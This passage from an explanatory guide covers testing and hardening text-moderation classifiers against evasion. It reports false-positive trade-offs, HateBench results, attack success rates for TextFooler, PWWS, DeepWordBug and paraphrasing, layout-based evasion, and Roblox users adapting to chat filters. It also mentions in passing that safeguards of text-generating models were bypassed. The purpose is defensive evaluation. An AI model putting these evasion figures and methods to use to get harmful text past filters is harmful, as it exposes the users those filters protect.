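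Suppose the original model catches 80% of unaltered violations and 30% of altered ones, and flags 1% of innocent posts. Hardening raises the share of altered violations it catches to 60%, but also raises the false-positive rate to 2%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many violations people have altered:

| Share of violations altered | Extra violations caught per day | Extra innocent posts flagged per day | Innocent posts per extra violation |
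|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 9,900 | 330 |
| 10% | 300 | 9,900 | 33 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 9,900 | 6.6 |

If a tenth of violations are altered, the share of flags that are correct falls from 43% to 28%. A platform that sends flagged posts to moderators would find 300 more violations each day but have 10,200 more posts to review, which would take 170 hours at a minute each. The extra review might be worthwhile for threats of violence but hardly for mild rudeness.

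The platform could also lower the original model's threshold until that model flagged 2% of innocent posts too, instead of hardening it. The original model would then catch more of the 9,000 unaltered violations. If the share it caught rose from 80% to 84%, it would catch 360 more, enough to outperform the hardened model.

Detecting a rise in false flags takes many posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, a team needs about 2,300 innocent posts per model if the two models score different posts, and fewer if both score the same ones. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 160,000 per model, although even that rise means 990 more wrong flags a day. Only one in a hundred randomly sampled posts is a violation, so the team needs a separate collection of violations to measure how many the model catches.

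### Why the new model needs new attacks

Teams often test a new model on the texts that fooled the old one. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, showed that this test can be misleading. They attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews with TextFooler, then retrained it twice on the same data without any hardening. They changed only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples.

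| BERT classifier | Single-sentence reviews: accuracy on the old examples | Single-sentence reviews: accuracy under a fresh attack | IMDB: accuracy on the old examples | IMDB: accuracy under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.7% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Retrained, first new seed | 45.4% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| Retrained, second new seed | 45.8% | 3.0% | 76.2% | 2.5% |

The retrained models seem to gain 40 to 73 points on the stored examples, but they are as easy to fool as the original. Those examples exploited quirks in the original model's weights, which differ after another training run. Step 4 therefore includes a control copy. If the control does as well as the hardened model on the stored examples, the hardening did not cause the improvement.

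Adversarial training also appears less effective when tested with fresh attacks. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data raised BERT's robust accuracy against TextFooler from 3.0% to 9.0% on single-sentence reviews and from 1.6% to 3.1% on IMDB.

Si and colleagues improved on adversarial training alone by also blending pairs of training texts inside the model. They mixed the numbers that represent two texts, for instance 70% of one and 30% of the other, and mixed the labels in the same proportion. This gives the model training points between its existing examples. With a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, robust accuracy against TextFooler rose from 6% to 52%, compared with 12.5% for adversarial training alone. BERT gained much less, reaching 17% at best. In both cases the training included examples from the attack used in the test, so the gain might not extend to other attacks.

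A success rate alone can miss part of an improvement. PWWS had to change 37% of the words in a review to attack the RoBERTa classifier without blending, and 60% with it. Changing that many words is more likely to lose the original meaning, and an evader may give up before finishing. Reporting success after 10, 50 and 200 queries would also show whether hardening has slowed attacks it hasn't stopped.

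### Attacks and groups to add

A team that trained its model on synonym swaps should also test it with misspellings, rewritten passages and added innocent text, because protection against one kind of attack often doesn't extend to another. It should also alter harmless posts to check for the extra false flags that Zhu and colleagues found.

Evasions written by people are harder to collect. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) contains 5,002 texts that got past the filters of shopping, social media and local-service platforms and that users later reported. A language model selected the ones that looked like deliberate evasion. The texts cover advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography and spam, so only some of them are suitable for testing a toxicity model.

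The collection contains only texts that beat a filter, so it can't show how often evasion fails, and it leaves out successful evasions that nobody reported. It is therefore more useful for comparing two models than for estimating how much either would miss in practice. A platform can build a similar set from its own user reports and keep the newest reports out of training. Testing on those would show how the model handles later tactics, which Sinha and colleagues found much harder for a classifier than the attacks it had trained on.

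The breakdown by group needs harmless posts of the kinds that models tend to misread. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech. They also missed hate speech that used coded language instead of slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people.

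One group can suffer from both errors at once, and an overall score for that group may not show this. To measure a false-positive rate of around 10% to within two percentage points, a team needs about 860 harmless posts for each group or dialect.

### HateBench and its replication

*HateBench*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, is the most thorough public test of widely used hate speech detectors. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 groups, defined by features such as religion, origin, disability or sexual orientation. They used both neutral and hostile prompts and sometimes bypassed the models' safeguards. Two people labelled each of the 11,016 outputs, and a third settled disagreements. Excluding refusals, the dataset contains 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

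In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study and added omni-moderation, the successor to OpenAI's text-moderation. The table gives F1 scores on the original texts before any attack. LFTW is a classifier from a project by Vidgen and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several rounds of human attacks.

| Detector | Original study | Replication |
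|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 86.4% | 84.4% |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 85.2% | 83.8% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | not tested | 83.8% |
| LFTW | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| Perspective | 82.1% | 81.9% |
| HSBERT | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Detoxify (Original) | 78.2% | 80.2% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 73.0% | 81.1% |

These scores look respectable partly because nearly half of the texts are hateful. Perspective's precision and recall in the original study imply that it flagged about 22% of the harmless texts. On the platform with a million posts, that rate would produce almost 218,000 wrong flags a day and fewer than 9,000 correct ones. The real rate would be much lower, because ordinary posts are easier to classify than these texts, which all concern a group that people often attack. Even so, F1 on a balanced test is a poor basis for choosing a model for a platform, where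 most posts are harmless.

The detectors also did worse on texts from GPT-4 than on those from GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 fell from 87.8% to 62.1%, and text-moderation's from 90.5% to 65.8%. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and the detectors misclassified much of this swearing as hate. On hateful and harmless comments written by people, none of the eight detectors scored above 75%.

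Thresholds were a problem in both studies. The original paper didn't report them, so Becker and colleagues had to reconstruct them from the stored scores. They then chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1. For Perspective and omni-moderation, F1 drops noticeably on either side of the best threshold, while for TweetHate, LFTW and the Detoxify models it changes little across a wide range of thresholds.

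A threshold that works best overall can work badly for texts about one group. In the replication, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one by someone who was glad to be gay. Most other detectors had the same problem. Becker and colleagues suspect that their choice of thresholds caused it, because it did not appear when they reran the analysis on the original study's results.

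For the attacks, Shen and colleagues used 120 hateful texts that Perspective, text-moderation and TweetHate had all flagged. Three of the researchers then judged whether a sample of the altered texts was still hateful towards the same group. Each cell in the next table gives the reported attack success rate, followed by that rate multiplied by the share of altered texts that were still hateful.

| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI text-moderation | TweetHate |
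|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% / 59% | 72.8% / 64% | 75.8% / 61% |
| PWWS | 93.3% / 67% | 90.3% / 75% | 88.3% / 68% |
| TextFooler | 96.6% / 71% | 97.4% / 90% | 97.5% / 84% |
| TextFooler, leaving group names alone | 85.2% / 81% | 95.5% / 92% | 95.2% / 95% |
| Paraphrasing by a language model | 82.4% / 29% | 93.9% / 42% | 83.3% / 33% |

Checking whether the altered texts are still hateful changes which attack looks most dangerous. Paraphrasing appears to evade text-moderation 94% of the time, but more than half of the paraphrases were no longer hateful towards the same group. TextFooler often succeeded by replacing the name of the group. When the researchers forbade this, its reported success rate fell, but it produced more texts that were still hateful. The figures for how many texts remained hateful are rough, because each is based on at most 30 texts. If 22 of 30 are still hateful,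 the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way.

Shen and colleagues did not attack LFTW, so the study can't show whether a classifier trained on human attacks also resists these programs.

Most of the attacks needed over 100 queries per text. TextFooler averaged 329 against Perspective and 222 against text-moderation. Shen and colleagues therefore suggest that providers watch for bursts of nearly identical queries. This would not stop every attack, because texts that the researchers had prepared offline against an imitation of each detector still got past the real one in 21% to 50% of cases.

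Becker and colleagues confirmed the main findings of Shen and colleagues. On the same 120 texts, most success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were within one percentage point of the originals, and the attacks ranked in nearly the same order. On 120 new texts, success rates against TweetHate and OpenAI's detector were about 6 points lower on average, so Becker and colleagues consider the original figures slightly too high. They attribute this to mismatched thresholds. Shen and colleagues selected texts that text-moderation scored above 0.055 but counted an attack as successful if the score fell below 0.37, and six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37 before being altered.

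That explanation is doubtful because the published rates for text-moderation fit 114 texts, not 120, so the original study seems to have already left out the six. Chance is a simpler explanation, since two samples of 120 texts can easily differ by 6 points.

The replication also found omni-moderation slightly more robust than the older text-moderation. On the same texts, attack success rates against the two models differed by about 5 points on average, and most were lower against omni-moderation. The clearest improvement was a 13-point drop in the success rate of the TextFooler version that leaves group names unchanged. But DeepWordBug's simple misspellings still got 71% of the texts past omni-moderation, and 8 in 10 of those that the team checked were as hateful as before. The tested version dates from September 2024, so these figures may not describe what OpenAI runs now. Jigsaw is closing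 Perspective, so the results for that service will soon be of historical interest only.

Becker and colleagues also repeated the tests on new texts, which they had a language model label because they couldn't label them all by hand. On the original texts, this model agreed with the human labels 86% of the time, and most of its mistakes were harmless texts labelled as hateful. Its F1 ranged from 75% on texts about Asian people to 96% on texts about Christians. Omni-moderation scored best on the new set, but the labelling model also came from OpenAI, so the two may tend to label texts the same way. A team that uses a language model to label its test set should choose one unrelated to the models under test and compare its labels with human labels for each group the texts are about.

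### Harmful text in the visual layout

Yang, Malloy and colleagues found in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (USENIX Security, 2026) that thirteen widely used moderation systems mostly missed harmful messages conveyed by the visual layout of text, although most human readers recognised them.

Adjusting the detectors' threshold is the easiest response, but it helped little. Even the best setting caught few of these texts, and aggressive settings made the detectors much less accurate on a balanced mix of harmful and harmless texts. Stripping colours and other formatting before classification removes only some of the visual cues, because plain text still has layout and capital letters.

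A platform that runs its own BERT or RoBERTa classifier can fine-tune it on examples of adversarial texts, though Yang and colleagues warn that this takes careful design for each task. Adding instructions or examples to a language model's prompt is less promising, because the results depend on the exact wording and don't carry over well to new layouts. They recommend building the model so that its decision stays the same when only the presentation of a text changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a hosted service have to wait for the vendor to do it. The paper discusses these defences but doesn't test them, so a team that adopts one should test it the same way as any other hardening.

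The same paper shows that two tests of one system can give very different results. Yang and colleagues report that DeepWordBug's texts evaded omni-moderation in 18.5% of cases, whereas the replication of HateBench reports 71%. The two teams used different texts and counted success differently. The 18.5% is the share of all altered texts that omni-moderation missed, and it had already missed 3% to 22% of unaltered texts, depending on the category. Both figures are hard to interpret without the miss rate before the attack.

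### What a test can't show

An attack program works on one text, stops when it succeeds and retains nothing for the next text, whereas people come back the next day and copy what worked for others. Kaushik and Hasan (2026) observed some of this behavior in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. In 2024 and 2025, they recorded about two million chat messages from 105,214 users in four popular games on Roblox, a platform with many child users. They then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had masked before. These users kept changing their wording in response to the filter and got better at evading it over time.

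The filter caught isolated explicit words but often missed danger that emerged over several messages. A test of single posts can't reveal this weakness, so a team that moderates chat should also test on whole conversations.

Kaushik and Hasan don't report how often users evaded the filter. The filter masked part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%, but that figure includes only what it caught. They also used a language model to find conversations that looked unsafe, and confirmed 322 of the 440 they reviewed. Those figures cover unsafe chat that remained visible, whether or not anyone had tried to disguise it. The sample of 94 users can't be used to estimate a rate either, because the researchers chose them from people the filter had already caught.

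Platforms seldom publish how often users deliberately get past their filters. The closest figures come from experiments with warning prompts at Twitter and OpenWeb, where about a fifth to a quarter of edits disguised a word. But these figures cover only edits by people who had just seen a warning. They don't measure the share of all violations that people alter, which is needed for the cost calculation.

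A platform can estimate it by having people label a random sample of the posts that passed its filter. In the example above, with a tenth of violations altered, the original model misses 2,500 violations a day, of which 700 are altered. A sample of 10,000 posts that passed would contain about 25 missed violations, only 7 of them altered. Finding 100 altered ones would take about 140,000 labels. User reports are much cheaper, but they miss evasions that nobody objected to or that only willing readers saw.
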